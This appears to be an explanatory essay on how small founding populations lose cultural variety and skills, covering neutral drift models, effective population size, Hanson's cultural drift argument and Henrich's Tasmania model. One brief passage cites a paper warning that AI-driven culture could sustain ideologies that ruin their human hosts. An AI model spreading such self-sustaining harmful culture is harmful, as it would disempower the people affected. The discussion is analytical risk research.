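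The regressions cannot separate these explanations, because distance from Africa is a proxy for both. The comparison of migrants' children doesn't either, since children both inherit genes from their parents and learn from them. Galor and colleagues also don't measure whether groups with less genetic diversity invent fewer stories.

The simple cultural explanation is doubtful because most of these foundings happened many thousands of years ago, and people have been making up and borrowing stories ever since. If saddlebacks can rebuild a varied repertoire in 11 years, a shortage of stories among the first people in South America should have disappeared long ago unless something kept variety low. A lasting biological limit on innovation would keep it low. Long isolation from other peoples might too, by leaving fewer stories to borrow, as might some feature of the environment that the adjustments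 miss.

In their most recent paper, Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026, in *Cultural Evolution*) put the earlier results into a general theory. Migration and economic change leave people with inherited habits that no longer suit their circumstances. Three forces then change the culture. The traits parents pass on shift towards what suits the new environment, people copy their contemporaries, and traits become more common if they help the people who have them. The theory predicts that societies whose ancestors lived in very different environments will have very different cultures. It also predicts that descendants of more diverse prehistoric populations will still have more diverse cultures, even though a shared environment and shared norms make people more alike. Galor and colleagues report support for both predictions and add a new kind of evidence, how people depict common concepts in pictures.

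The theory gives founders a smaller role than a pure sampling account would. They determine how much variety a society starts with, and adaptation, copying and selection then change it over thousands of years. But the new paper explains present cultural diversity by the diversity of prehistoric populations, so it doesn't show whether the settlers lacked variety in their traditions or in their genes.

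### Less disagreement and lost values

The survey results, which seem closest to the question of whether founding groups lose values, measure how much people disagree. Disagreement can shrink without any value disappearing. Suppose 20% of people in one country choose each of five answers to a question, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In another country, 50% choose the middle answer, 20% choose each answer next to it and 5% choose each extreme. The spread is 37% smaller in the second country, a larger difference than Galor and colleagues found among migrants' children, yet every opinion still has supporters. The change could even be an improvement if people had come to agree for good reasons.

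Another problem is that Galor and colleagues measure spread with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. Some of the differences in spread they measure may therefore be differences in average opinion. For example, two countries might answer a question on a scale from 1 to 10 with the same standard deviation of 2, but with averages of 4 and 7. Their coefficients would be 50% and 29%, so the first country would look much more diverse. If the scale were numbered in the opposite direction, the averages would swap and the second country would look more diverse.

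Fixed questionnaires also miss any value that nobody thought to ask about. Counts of folklore motifs come closer to measuring lost content, though a motif may be missing from the catalogue only because no folklorist recorded it.

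## Do inherited traits wander at random after the founding?

Drift can still remove a value after it reaches a new settlement, and drift continues as long as people copy one another. How far it moves a culture depends on how many people others learn from and whether anything pulls the culture back.

### The neutral model

The simplest account of drift is the neutral model, which culture researchers borrowed from population genetics. It starts with N people who each hold one variant of some trait. N learners then replace them. Each learner copies the variant of a randomly chosen member of the old generation or, with a small probability μ, invents a new one. If m people hold a variant, each learner therefore adopts it with probability (m/N) × (1 − μ). The model is called "neutral" because no variant is inherently more attractive to learners than another.

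Suppose for now that nobody invents anything. If half the population holds a variant, the best guess is that half of the next generation will too. The actual share will typically differ from that by about 11 percentage points in a population of 20, and by 1.6 points in a population of 1,000. Nothing in the model corrects these differences, so they accumulate until everyone holds the same variant.

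A variant's chance of taking over equals its current share. After enough generations, everyone's variant traces back through a chain of copying to one person in the starting population. Since learners choose at random, each starting member is equally likely to be that person. A conviction held by only one of 20 founders therefore has a 5% chance of becoming universal and a 95% chance of dying out.

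Variety also declines at a steady rate. In a population of N people, the chance that two people hold different variants falls by a fraction 1/N each generation, for the same reason that heterozygosity falls in genes. It halves in about 14 generations in a population of 20 and about 690 in a population of 1,000, or roughly 340 and 17,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years. Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022) explain in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* that population size affects the speed of drift but not its eventual outcome.

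Innovation prevents complete uniformity. According to Kandler and Crema, in *Analysing Cultural Frequency Data*, the chance that two random people share a variant settles near 1/(1 + 2Nμ), where N is the population size and μ is the chance that a learner invents something new. If one learner in 200 does so, two people share a variant 17% of the time in a population of 500 and 83% of the time in a population of 20. The amount of variety then stays roughly constant, but every variant eventually dies out. A society could therefore be as diverse as its founders and share none of their values.

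### Pots and baby names

Archaeologists were the first to try the model on real cultures. Neiman (1995), in *Stylistic Variation in Evolutionary Perspective*, applied it to Woodland-period pottery from Illinois and found that drift and innovation alone could account for the changes in decoration. Kandler and Shennan (2013) note that this result contradicted earlier views of the period.

Hahn and Bentley (2003), in *Drift as a mechanism for cultural change*, studied the 1,000 most common American boys' and girls' names in each decade of the twentieth century. In every decade a few names were extremely popular and a great many were rare. The proportions stayed nearly the same although the population more than tripled and the names kept changing. Mildred, the ninth most common girls' name in the 1900s, had left the list by the 1990s. By then the most common was Ashley, which was not on the list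 before the 1950s. A simulation of random copying with occasional invention of new names reproduced the proportions almost exactly. Hahn and Bentley concluded that the pattern can arise without a preference for any name.

In *Random drift and culture change*, Bentley, Hahn and Shennan (2004) found similar patterns in patent citations and in pottery from the Merzbach valley in western Germany, where early farmers used 35 decorative motifs over about 400 years. Shennan and a colleague had already studied the pottery with different statistics and concluded that the neutral model did not fit, because potters in the later phases seemed to favour novelty. As Billiard and Alvergne (2017) recount in *Stochasticity in cultural evolution*, Kandler and Shennan later tracked how the motifs' frequencies changed over time and rejected the neutral model again.

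Disagreements like this arise because many ways of copying produce nearly the same mixture of common and rare variants at any one moment. Kandler and Crema simulated 500 people, some of whom favoured common variants and others rare ones. When these preferences were mild and cancelled out on average, the population looked as if everyone copied at random. They also describe a study of Hittite bowls in which the popularity of the types fitted the neutral model but was correlated with the bowls' physical features, which should not happen if potters had no preferences.

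Incomplete data can mislead too. *Inferring processes of cultural transmission* (O'Dwyer and Kandler, 2017) used every name registered in South Australia from 1944 to 2013. The full list did not fit the neutral model because too many names appeared once and never again, which suggested a bias against brand-new names. When O'Dwyer and Kandler dropped names with fewer than five uses over the whole period, the rest looked neutral. When they instead dropped names from any year in which they had fewer than five uses, parents seemed to prefer new names. Hahn and Bentley's data were also incomplete, covering only the top 1,000 names for each decade.

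Records of change over time give a stronger test. *Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture* (Newberry and Plotkin, 2021) followed the names of 245 million Americans born from 1935 onwards. Names given to about one baby in 10,000 grew by 1.4% a year on average, while names given to more than one in 100 shrank by 1.6% a year. Random copying would not produce this difference. The patterns were similar in France, Norway and the Netherlands. Biblical names also did better than others at every level of popularity. These findings can coexist with the Australian bias against new names, because Newberry and Plotkin left out the rarest names. A new name may be unlikely to get a second user, but if it does, its rarity may then help it spread.

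First names seemed a good candidate for random copying, since one name works about as well as another. If parents' tastes push even names in particular directions, people are unlikely to pick up moral convictions at random. But, as *Unbiased Cultural Transmission in Time-Averaged Archaeological Assemblages* (2012) explains, a poor fit to the neutral model does not mean that drift is absent. Drift occurs in any finite population because some people attract more learners than others by chance, whether or not learners also have preferences. The question is whether drift is strong enough to override those preferences.

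### A thousand people who drift like twenty

The number of people in a society, N, is often a bad guide to the strength of drift. Effective population size, Ne, is the size of an idealized population, in which everyone is equally likely to be copied, that would drift as fast as the real one. Deffner and colleagues worked out that, for culture in a population of constant size, Ne is (N − 1) divided by the variance in the number of learners per person, which measures how unequally people share the teaching.

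Suppose 1,000 people learn a custom from 20 members of the previous generation. Each of the 20 has about 50 learners and the other 980 have none, so the average is still one learner per person. The squared distance from that average is 49² for each teacher and 1 for everyone else, which gives a mean of 49. Chance differences among the teachers raise the variance to about 50. Dividing 999 by 50 gives an effective size of about 20. Repeating the calculation for other numbers of teachers shows how quickly variety would disappear without innovation.

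| Teachers per generation, among 1,000 people | Variance in learners per person | Effective size | Variety left after 50 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 95% |
| 200 | 5 | 200 | 78% |
| 20 | 50 | 20 | 8% |
| 5 | 200 | 5 | almost none |

More learners would not raise the effective size, which would still be 20 if a million people all learned from 20 teachers. The model picks new teachers at random in each generation, but real teachers may hold their positions because of their views, which would add a bias to the drift.

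A past bottleneck also lowers the effective size. Deffner and colleagues imagine a population of 1,000 that fell to 10 people ten generations ago and recovered at once, which gives it an effective size of about 92. If one learner in ten invented a new variant, they would expect this population to have 41 variants and a population that had always numbered 500 to have 223. They add that real cultures may recover from such a crash much faster than genes do.

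Every trait has its own effective size. A village might learn its recipes from hundreds of cooks and its theology from one priest. Effective size also depends on the shape of the social network. In simulations, networks with a few highly connected people had effective sizes well below their real sizes, while networks of close-knit local circles had effective sizes slightly above them, because a rare variant could survive within a circle. Even a little migration between two populations greatly increased the variety in each, although it left the effective size unchanged. A small founding group can therefore stay varied if it keeps in touch with other people.

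### What opposes drift?

According to Billiard and Alvergne, the archaeologist Lewis Binford, who tried to define cultural drift in the 1960s, doubted that it was strong enough to change a society's norms. He thought it could explain only minor differences between groups' artefacts. Three tendencies in how people learn support his doubt, though none of them reliably preserves what the founders valued.

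Conformity is a tendency to adopt common variants more often than their share alone would predict. In one version that Deffner and colleagues simulated, a variant's appeal is proportional to its share raised to the power 1.5. If 60% of people hold one norm and 40% hold its rival, the expected split is about 65 to 35 in the next generation and 71 to 29 in the one after. Conformity protects a norm that nearly everyone holds, because it tends to reverse small chance losses, but it also makes minority values disappear faster than they would under random copying. It can also make an accident of the founding permanent. A value that 40% of a source population holds will be the majority view among 20 random founders about 13% of the time, and strong conformity would then tend to make it nearly universal. A preference for rare variants, as with baby names, has the opposite effect and preserves variety.

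People also prefer some variants for their content, such as when a rule seems fair or a story is moving. Whether such a preference wins out depends on the effective population size. Suppose learners are 5% more likely to copy a certain value than its rival, and one person in 20 holds it at the start. By a standard approximation from population genetics, the value has a 99% chance of taking over if the effective size is 1,000, but only an 11% chance if it is 20. Under pure drift, the chance would be 5% at either size. Less preferred values can also take over in small groups. If half the people hold a value that learners are 5% less likely to copy, it still takes over 27% of the time at an effective size of 20, and practically never at 1,000. A preference that doubled a value's rate of copying would usually overwhelm drift at either size.

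The anthropologist Dan Sperber and others stress a different process. People rarely copy an idea exactly. They hear part of it and reconstruct the rest, and because human minds are alike, their versions tend towards similar forms, which researchers call cultural attractors. The captive zebra finches that returned to normal wild song within four generations may be an example from another species.

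Even a weak attractor limits wandering. Suppose that chance moves a group's average on some scale by about one point per generation. After 100 generations of pure drift, the average will typically be 10 points from where it started. If each generation also moves 20% of the way back towards an attractor, the average will typically end up within about 1.7 points of that attractor. But the attractor may be far from the founders' own position. If the founders held a demanding ideal that most people find unnatural, attraction would pull their descendants away from it in a predictable direction. Billiard and Alvergne point out that existing models of attraction cover only average change and leave out chance, so researchers have had little basis for comparing the strength of attraction and chance.

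### Selection between cultures

All these forces operate among people who learn from one another, but selection can also act on whole societies if some cultures are better than others at helping their members survive, have children or win wars. Drift and founding make this easier because they make separate groups differ. If a hundred small colonies each lose something important, the colonies whose losses do least harm can outgrow or replace the rest, which can't happen if there is only one colony.

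The economist Robin Hanson thinks that humanity is losing this protection. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he starts from the common experience of growing old and finding that even what seemed to be society's deepest values have changed. In his essay *Our Big Oops*, he argues that a culture stays adaptive, or suited to surviving and spreading, only if there is enough variety and selection to keep up with changes in its surroundings and with its own drift. He compares this to driving, where a car stays on the road only if the driver can see and steer well enough for its speed and the curves ahead.

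Hanson argues that the balance was good three hundred years ago. The world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures that changed reluctantly, and war, famine and disease often destroyed those that went wrong. Since then, these cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones and finally into a single culture of the world's elites. Cultures hardly ever die now because of wealth, health and peace. The world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and activists push for large changes in norms for reasons mostly unrelated to survival. The main remaining selection comes from differences in birth rates, which take centuries to have an effect.

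Hanson thinks selection still works well on technologies and business methods, because individuals and firms can easily try new ones. But he worries about norms that a person cannot easily abandon alone, such as expectations about marriage, work, education and the number of children to have. He regards low fertility as the clearest sign that such norms have become maladaptive, and finds it plausible that rising mental illness and excessive regulation are others. He expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, and innovation to stop. Insular groups with many children, such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews), would then inherit the world. If the 43,000 Amish of Lancaster County kept doubling every twenty years, they would number eight billion in about 350 years.

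### Objections to Hanson's argument

Most of the changes that worry Hanson have a direction, whereas drift in the geneticists' sense has none. Fertility has fallen in country after country, which would be an odd coincidence if each were changing at random. People with effective contraception and secure incomes have obvious reasons to change their norms about sex and saving. Hanson allows for this by using "drift" both for random walks away from adaptive behaviour and for predictable change, such as a return to foragers' habits once the pressures that made people into farmers had eased. Even random changes will usually harm a well-adapted culture, because it has many more ways to get worse than to get better. But evidence that norms are changing in a predictable direction is not evidence of drift in the neutral model's sense, and small numbers of people or teachers need not have caused the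 change.

Another objection is that "maladaptive" does not mean "bad". *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a response to a 2024 talk by Hanson, points out that if the Amish replaced modern liberal societies, selection between cultures would be working as it should. The losses Hanson fears, such as less innovation and less liberty, are losses by the standards of the culture that would disappear. Hanson agreed in the comments, and said that people who value their culture should want to prevent its replacement, just as Romans who liked theirs should have wanted to stop Christianity from replacing it. He added that the fall of a global culture would be widely destructive. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that anyone who wants to achieve something through their descendants needs those descendants to exist.

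That reply shows that a value must survive to have a future, but it doesn't show that the surviving values are good. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, by a writer who interviewed Hanson and largely agrees with his diagnosis, finds something circular in asking people to restore selection to save what they treasure, since selection would remove some of it. The remedies have the same problem. Hanson says that splitting the world into many insular societies would help but would greatly slow innovation, and that reviving poverty, war and disease might help but would do severe harm.

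The forecast of decline is less certain than the general mechanism. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* calls the predicted end of innovation the weakest part of the case. The economist Charles Jones, whose model Hanson uses, wrote that his results are "not a forecast". The anthropologist Robert Boyd argues that universities and other specialised institutions have made innovation less dependent on numbers, and that he would worry about a population of 100,000 but not about a modest fall from ten billion. Hanson thinks Boyd has overlooked the relevant economics, but accepts that growth could continue if machines replaced the missing people soon enough. The Amish may also change, and a commenter on the response to Hanson's talk suggests that liberal groups would split off from them as they grew.

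### Harmful cultures and their hosts

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the more limited claim that selection between cultures put a rough limit on how much harm a culture could do. Every practice has needed living people to carry it on, so a culture that badly damaged its own community tended to disappear when that community lost out to others. The paper does not assume that this selection favours good values. Some practices spread because they help the people who adopt them, as recipes and ways of settling disputes do, while others spread by exploiting psychological weaknesses or by coercion.

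The limit is loose. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that many ideologies and social structures have lasted a long time while harming the people who lived under them. This kind of selection does not work against an unjust custom that leaves a society no weaker or makes it better at war. They argue from the theory of cultural evolution and general historical observation, and do not measure how often harmful cultures failed or how long it took. The limit also depends on competition, so a society without rivals could keep a ruinous custom until it collapsed on its own.

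Kulveit and colleagues raise the point because they think AI could remove the limit. If machines create and spread culture, an ideology no longer needs a healthy human community to sustain it and could keep spreading after ruining the people who first adopted it.

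## How could a small population lose skills that everyone tries to copy?

Drift removes traits by chance, so easy skills can disappear as well as hard ones, and somebody may later reinvent what was lost. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a steadier kind of loss in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). It affects hard skills most and can happen even if everyone values a skill and learns it from the best person available. Henrich developed his model to explain why Aboriginal Tasmanians had much simpler tools than mainland Australians. Archaeologists dispute that case, but the mechanism could operate in any small, isolated population.

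### One master and many students

In *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, Henrich (2006) describes an archery grandmaster who scores 150 on a test and trains 1,000 novices. Few of them score near 150, and the most common score is about 30. The best student then becomes grandmaster and trains the next class. Henrich asks what would happen to archery over time, and what would happen if each class had only 10 students.

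In the model, students' results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of high values. With Henrich's numbers, about one student in 400 beats the grandmaster. A class of 1,000 should contain two or three such students, and its best will score about 180 on average, so the next class has a better teacher. In a class of 10, the best student will score about 88 on average. If that student trains ten more, the best of them will score about 25.

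In both the large class and the small one, nearly every copy is worse than the original. The large class keeps the skill because it has more chances of a rare success, through talent, luck or experiment, and because the next class copies only that success.

### The formula

In the model, each of N learners copies the most skilled member of the previous generation and typically falls short by α, which is 120 points in the archery example. Results vary around that typical shortfall by β, which is 20 points.

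Two facts about the Gumbel distribution give the change in average skill from one generation to the next. First, a few very good results pull the average up, so the average learner falls short of the master by α − 0.577β, slightly less than the typical shortfall. Second, the best of N people is on average β × ln N above the average of their own generation, where ln is the natural logarithm. Average skill therefore rises by β × ln N because everyone copies the best person, and falls by α − 0.577β because they copy imperfectly:

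change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The population keeps the skill only if this change is not negative, which requires N to be at least exp(α/β − 0.577). The ratio α/β measures how hard the skill is to copy. The table compares pools of three sizes and gives the change per generation in units of β.

| Difficulty (α/β) | Smallest pool that keeps the skill | Change with 4,000 learners | With 800 learners | With 20 learners |
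|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | +5.87 | +4.26 | +0.57 |
| 5 | 83 | +3.87 | +2.26 | −1.43 |
| 7 | about 620 | +1.87 | +0.26 | −3.43 |
| 8 | about 1,670 | +0.87 | −0.74 | −4.43 |
| 9 | about 4,550 | −0.13 | −1.74 | −5.43 |

Henrich roughly estimates Tasmania's pool at 800 people. He starts from 4,000 inhabitants and leaves out children, the oldest adults and one sex, since men and women did different work. If isolation had cut the pool from 4,000 to 800, a skill with a difficulty of 5 would have kept improving, though more slowly, while a skill with a difficulty of 8 would have started to decline. Only about one learner in 3,000 surpasses the master at the harder skill, so the chance that anyone does so in a given generation would have fallen from 74% to 24%.

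Even if a gifted person in a small population brings the skill back to its old level, the next generation falls short again and the skill fades as before. Henrich thinks this explains long absences better than drift does, because drift doesn't prevent a useful skill from spreading again once somebody has reinvented it.

The smallest pool of learners that can sustain a skill grows exponentially with the skill's difficulty, α/β, by a factor of about 2.7 for each extra unit. In a textbook simulation in *Chapter 13 Demography*, that minimum was about 639 for a difficulty of 7 and 4,806 for a difficulty of 9, close to the formula's results.

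Variation among learners helps because it occasionally produces a student who surpasses the teacher. If all students misunderstand the same step in the same way, α is large and β is small, and even a very large class may not contain anyone who gets it right. If copying is perfect, α and β are both zero, so every student matches the teacher and the skill neither declines nor improves.

Under the formula, skill rises or falls forever at a constant rate. In the tutorial *Model 9*, Mesoudi calls this unrealistic and suggests that α should grow as a skill improves, because better techniques are harder to learn. Improvement would then stop once α reached β(0.577 + ln N), which is 8.87β for 4,000 learners and 7.26β for 800. With five times as many learners, the larger population could therefore sustain a skill only about a fifth harder to copy.

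### Does everyone learn from the best?

The model assumes that all children learn from one teacher, which doesn't happen in any real population. Henrich replies that this assumption is conservative, because it makes loss less likely. If people can learn only from those nearby, they have fewer teachers to choose from, and hard skills are more likely to be lost. In a population divided into isolated groups of ten learners, even a skill with a difficulty of 3 would slowly decline.

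Henrich also considered what happens if some people copy a parent instead of the best person. In his formula, skill then changes more slowly, but the smallest pool of learners that can sustain it stays the same size. This result assumes that children match their parents' skill on average. If they fall short, the population still keeps the skill as long as those who copy the best person would be a large enough pool by themselves. If half of all learners copy the best person, the total pool therefore needs to be at most twice as large. If nobody does, extra people make no difference, because each family's skill declines separately.

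In 2009 Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas built a more realistic model to explain cultural gains, such as the appearance of art, musical instruments and better hunting tools in the Upper Palaeolithic. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, describes how it works. Each child first learns from a parent, with the usual errors. The child can then learn from another adult who is more skilled than the child, and is more likely to pick one who is much more skilled. The child keeps the new skill level only if it is higher than the old one. Powell, Shennan and Thomas found that larger populations reached higher levels of skill. More migration between groups had the same effect, so well-connected small groups can act as one large population.

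Vaesen then changed how children choose the second teacher. When they chose at random, or preferred adults whose skill was close to the most common level, the advantage of large populations disappeared. Assuming that people choose good teachers makes improvement easier, so it makes loss harder to explain and gain easier to explain. Vaesen therefore accepted Henrich's use of the assumption to explain loss, but rejected Powell, Shennan and Thomas's use of it to explain gain.

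*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) rejected Henrich's use of it as well. The paper reported that population size has no effect on skill if people copy the most common behaviour or learn only from a parent, and that it matters only within a certain range if they choose teachers at random.

Henrich's defence doesn't fully answer this objection. It shows that a small population would still lose hard skills if people chose their teachers badly. But if people learned only from their parents, a large population would lose those skills too, so a fall in population size could not explain why one population lost them while another kept them. The theory works only if at least some learners seek out unusually skilled people.

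Evidence about whom people learn from is mixed. Vaesen and colleagues cite several studies in which people in small-scale societies learned mainly from their parents. Siberian hunter-gatherers later refined what their parents had taught them, copying peers, common practice or successful individuals depending on the skill. Fijian villagers, however, preferred successful teachers for fishing, growing yams and using medicinal plants. Henrich noted that some estimates of parents' share of teaching are as low as 5%, far below the disputed figure for the Aka. He also warned that when children learn first from parents and later from experts, researchers can easily conclude that they learned only from their parents.

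### How rare must the best learner be?

The anthropologist Dwight Read objected in 2006 that Henrich had illustrated the model with difficulties above 4, which greatly exaggerated the number of people needed. In *The Evolution of Cultural Complexity*, Andersson and Read (2016) repeat Read's example that if "very skilled" means the top 5% of people, a camp of 20 should contain about one very skilled person. In a later review, *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution*, Read and Andersson write that for the model to work as claimed, "implausibly high skill levels must be assumed".

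Henrich replied that high values of α/β are necessary only because he let everyone learn from the best person. If people are worse at choosing whom to copy, easier skills will decline too. He also considered the high values realistic for complex skills, and offered the archery class, with a difficulty of 6, as a plausible case.

The archery class also shows why critics are sceptical. The tradition stays at its old level only if some student scores 150 when the typical score is 30. The long tail of the Gumbel distribution makes such students fairly common. If scores had the same average and standard deviation but followed an ordinary bell curve, the best of 1,000 students would score about 125, and archery would decline even in the large class. The class would need more than 50,000 students to keep the skill, compared with about 230 under the Gumbel distribution.

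Vaesen confirmed that in Henrich's model, larger populations still sustain harder skills when learners' results follow a bell curve. But skill then depends less on population size, so it takes a bigger fall in population to explain a given loss. Nobody knows which curve real skills follow, so the prediction that more learners help is much firmer than any particular population figure from the model.

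Later models also give different numbers. Andersson and Read describe one by Kobayashi and Aoki in which generations overlap, so people can learn from several age groups, and much smaller populations are enough to maintain skills. In another, by Andersson and Törnberg, population size matters a great deal below about 15 people, but its effect diminishes quickly above that. Andersson and Read conclude that population size may be one of several influences on culture but cannot be the main one.

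### What counts as a complex skill?

Henrich's formula describes how well people perform a skill whose difficulty stays fixed. He used it to explain why a whole culture became simpler, but that also requires assuming that people performed the hard skills so badly that they gave them up, while the easier ones survived. Andersson and Read point out that a badly made tool may also be simpler. If a skill gets easier to copy as it deteriorates, its decline may stop at a cruder version that the population can sustain.

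The society must also have skills close to the limit of what it can maintain. Andersson and Read imagine a population of 20,000 whose hardest skill needs only 20 learners. That population could fall to 5,000 without losing any skills. They think most foragers were in this position, because each band of a few dozen people needed to have all the skills it relied on. If they are right, the size of a single band matters more than the size of the wider population.

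Other researchers define a tool's complexity by the number of its parts or, following the economist Herbert Simon, by how much the parts depend on one another. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) tested Simon's definition by simulating populations of 10 and 500 people over 100 generations. Each technology was a string of choices, and changing one choice could improve or spoil the effect of others, much as a heavier spear point might need a different shaft.

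The larger population did better with simple technologies. With highly interdependent ones, it still produced better individuals, but it no longer reliably accumulated more improvements. Good teachers stood out less from everyone else, and a single copying error could upset several parts at once. Population size therefore matters less when a skill is complex in Simon's sense. Henrich's model implies the opposite for skills that are hard to copy.

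### Can practice make up for lost numbers?

Vaesen and colleagues also object that Henrich treats people's ability as fixed. Skill depends heavily on practice, so a population that has lost its most gifted members could spend more time on learning, or accept a somewhat worse result. They imagine fishers whose catch with nets falls from 100 fish a day to 90 after a disease kills some of them. The fishers might switch to simpler hand lines, but they might also carry on as before because they have fewer people to feed, or eat more of something else, or trade with neighbours.

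The formula implies that small improvements in how people learn can make up for large losses of people. A pool of 800 loses a skill with a difficulty of 8, but it could keep that skill if practice reduced the typical shortfall by about 9%. Without that improvement, the pool would need to double in size. *Chapter 13 Demography* notes that teaching could have a similar effect.

Read also argued that people sometimes choose simpler techniques because harder ones take too long to master. Henrich replied by asking how a learner could judge this on an island where nobody throws boomerangs, since the learner wouldn't know how long boomerang throwing takes to learn or how much meat it brings in. For the same reason, extra practice can save a skill while good practitioners survive, but not after they are gone, because nobody then knows what to practise.

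### Beyond tools

Read had also argued that the model applies only to imitating physical movements, because people can pass on knowledge by explaining it. Henrich answered that he had always meant "skill" to include knowledge. When he separated the two in the mathematics, the same result held for each, so either could limit how well people perform.

Henrich wrote that "nothing about the model confines it to the domain of technology". By his account, it applies wherever people prefer to learn from successful or prestigious individuals and learn imperfectly. His example is what a community knows about plants and animals, and the paper's Spanish abstract adds beliefs, preferences and values. Henrich doesn't work through an example of a value. To apply the formula to one, a researcher would have to define what it means to hold that value more or less skilfully and show that people look for those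 who hold it best.

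## What happened in Tasmania?

People probably reached Tasmania on foot about 34,000 years ago, when the sea was lower and the island was the mountainous southern end of Australia. Between about 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising water flooded the plain between Tasmania and the mainland, leaving a strait that is now about 200 km wide. The archaeologist Rhys Jones (1978), in *Calories and Bytes*, called the isolation that followed the longest of any people on record. He estimated that about 4,000 people lived on the island when Europeans arrived, in some 80 bands of about 50. The bands formed nine larger groups, each with a common language and customs.

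The Tasmanians then had the simplest technology of any known people. Henrich counts about 24 kinds of item in their entire toolkit. Aboriginal people on the other side of the strait had nearly all of those and hundreds more. This gap may have arisen because Tasmanians lost things their ancestors had, or because mainlanders acquired new things after the flood. Archaeologists could tell which from objects in old Tasmanian deposits, but few kinds of object survive that long.

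### Evidence from the ground

The clearest evidence of loss concerns bone tools. Tasmanians were making them at least 18,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, in the north-west, there is one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers 7,000 years old, one for every fifteen in layers 4,000 years old, and none in layers younger than about 3,500 years. The variety and quality of the bone tools also fell. Tasmanians may have stopped making them at different times in different places, since one bone point of the usual type came from a deposit above charcoal about 3,000 years old. European observers tried to record everything Tasmanians made, but never mentioned a bone tool.

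Fish seem to have supplied about a fifth of Tasmanians' meat between 8,000 and 5,000 years ago, less than seals but three times as much as wallabies. Fish bones then became rarer, and about 3,800 years ago they too disappeared from sites all over the island. The proportions of other foods hardly changed.

The evidence for other losses is indirect or missing.

| Item | Earlier evidence in Tasmania | When Europeans arrived |
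|---|---|---|
| Bone tools | Present for at least 14,000 years | None |
| Fish | Bones common from 8,000 to 5,000 years ago | People refused to eat it |
| Warm skin clothing | Wear marks on bone tools | Loose wallaby skins, with grease and ochre on bare skin |
| Fish traps | About 30 species of fish, without those that are easiest to spear | None |
| Nets, boomerangs, spear-throwers, barbed spears, tools with handles | None; researchers infer them from the mainland | None |

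Jones acknowledged that the losses in the last row were inferences, writing that "we might infer" the loss of boomerangs, barbed spearheads, ground-edge axes and the attachment of handles to tools. His oldest ground-edge axes were 23,000 years old, but they came from Arnhem Land, at the opposite end of the continent, so they are weak evidence that the Tasmanians' ancestors had such axes. He also described a set of small stone tools and a better way of fixing stone to a handle with gum, which spread across the mainland between 6,000 and 4,000 years ago. Tasmanians can't have lost these, because the sea had cut the island off before they spread.

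Written accounts can also leave out things that people did. A main source is the journal that George Augustus Robinson kept from 1829 to 1834 while travelling among Aboriginal bands for the colonial government. By then war with the settlers and disease had killed most of the island's people. Henrich notes that at least some Tasmanian groups could probably make fire, and that a detailed investigation by Beth Gott has cast serious doubt on writers' long-held belief that they could not.

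### Jones's story of decline

Jones explained the simple toolkit with the general rule that the number of ideas is proportional to the number of interacting minds. He also appealed to the second law of thermodynamics, under which disorder in a closed system tends to increase, concluding, "Entropy increase is the fate of all isolated human systems." Making a tool requires information that people pass down, and he thought this information would gradually degrade in an isolated society, as a message does when people repeat it.

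The physics is only a metaphor. As Jones explained earlier in the same lecture, living things become more ordered by taking in energy from outside, and Tasmanians did that by eating. His own measurements are also evidence against general decay. In Tasmanian stone tools, the length of cutting edge per gram of stone rose over the last 8,000 years, though it reached only about 55% of the mainland figure.

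Jones believed that religious life had declined too. He described Tasmanian ceremonies as "terribly attenuated" compared with the mainland's large gatherings and elaborate funerals. But he also reported that people all over Australia buried or cremated their dead simply during the Ice Age, and that elaborate funerals appeared on the mainland only with the small stone tools. By that account, Tasmanians kept the older custom, so their simpler funerals are not evidence of loss.

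Elsewhere Jones wrote of a "slow strangulation of the mind", and critics attacked the political implications. The dispute grew with the 1978 film *The Last Tasmanian*, which Jones helped make. Aboriginal Tasmanians objected that the film treated their people as extinct, even though their community had survived and was campaigning for its rights. Henrich rejects the idea of a general decline and assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities.

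### A smaller pool of learners

Henrich argues that the flood reduced the number of people who could learn from one another, so difficult skills declined while easy ones survived. Unlike Jones's rule, this explanation allows for stone tools improving while other skills disappeared. It also explains better than drift does why bone tools never returned in the next three thousand years.

The explanation works only if the flood shrank the pool. In his 2006 reply to Read, Henrich offers several signs that Tasmanian bands were in contact with one another. After Europeans introduced dogs, hunting with them spread rapidly across the island. About 2,500 years ago, stone from one quarry was reaching sites along the western and northern coasts, and natural glass from a single source has been found across 15,000 square kilometres. This evidence concerns only contact within Tasmania. Henrich accepts that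 the explanation also needs ideas to have flowed between Tasmania and what is now Victoria before the flood, because otherwise losing the land bridge would not have changed the size of the pool.

The timing also fits Henrich's formula awkwardly. With 800 learners, the formula predicts that a skill of difficulty 8 would fall in about eight generations, or 200 years, by as much as the gap between his archery grandmaster and a typical student. Bone tools took about 4,500 years to disappear. For the same fall to take that long, the number of learners would have had to stay within about 3% of the minimum needed to sustain the skill. Rising seas may explain part of the delay, since they kept shrinking the land for another 6,000 to 7,000 years, from 115,000 to 67,800 square kilometres. The number of bone tools at a site is also only a rough guide to how well people made them. Still, the tools' eventual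 disappearance gives little support to a formula that allows such different speeds of decline.

### Did Tasmanians choose simpler tools?

Other researchers think Tasmanians gave things up for good reasons. Harry Allen argued that fish were not worth catching on an island with plenty of seals and mutton birds, which are fatty seabirds. Ron Vanderwal suggested that as the climate cooled, grease and ochre protected people better than clothes did. In *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, Read argued that Tasmanians' tools were good enough for their needs. He thought skills were more likely to disappear because people changed how they got food, or adopted other tools, than because there were too few experts to copy.

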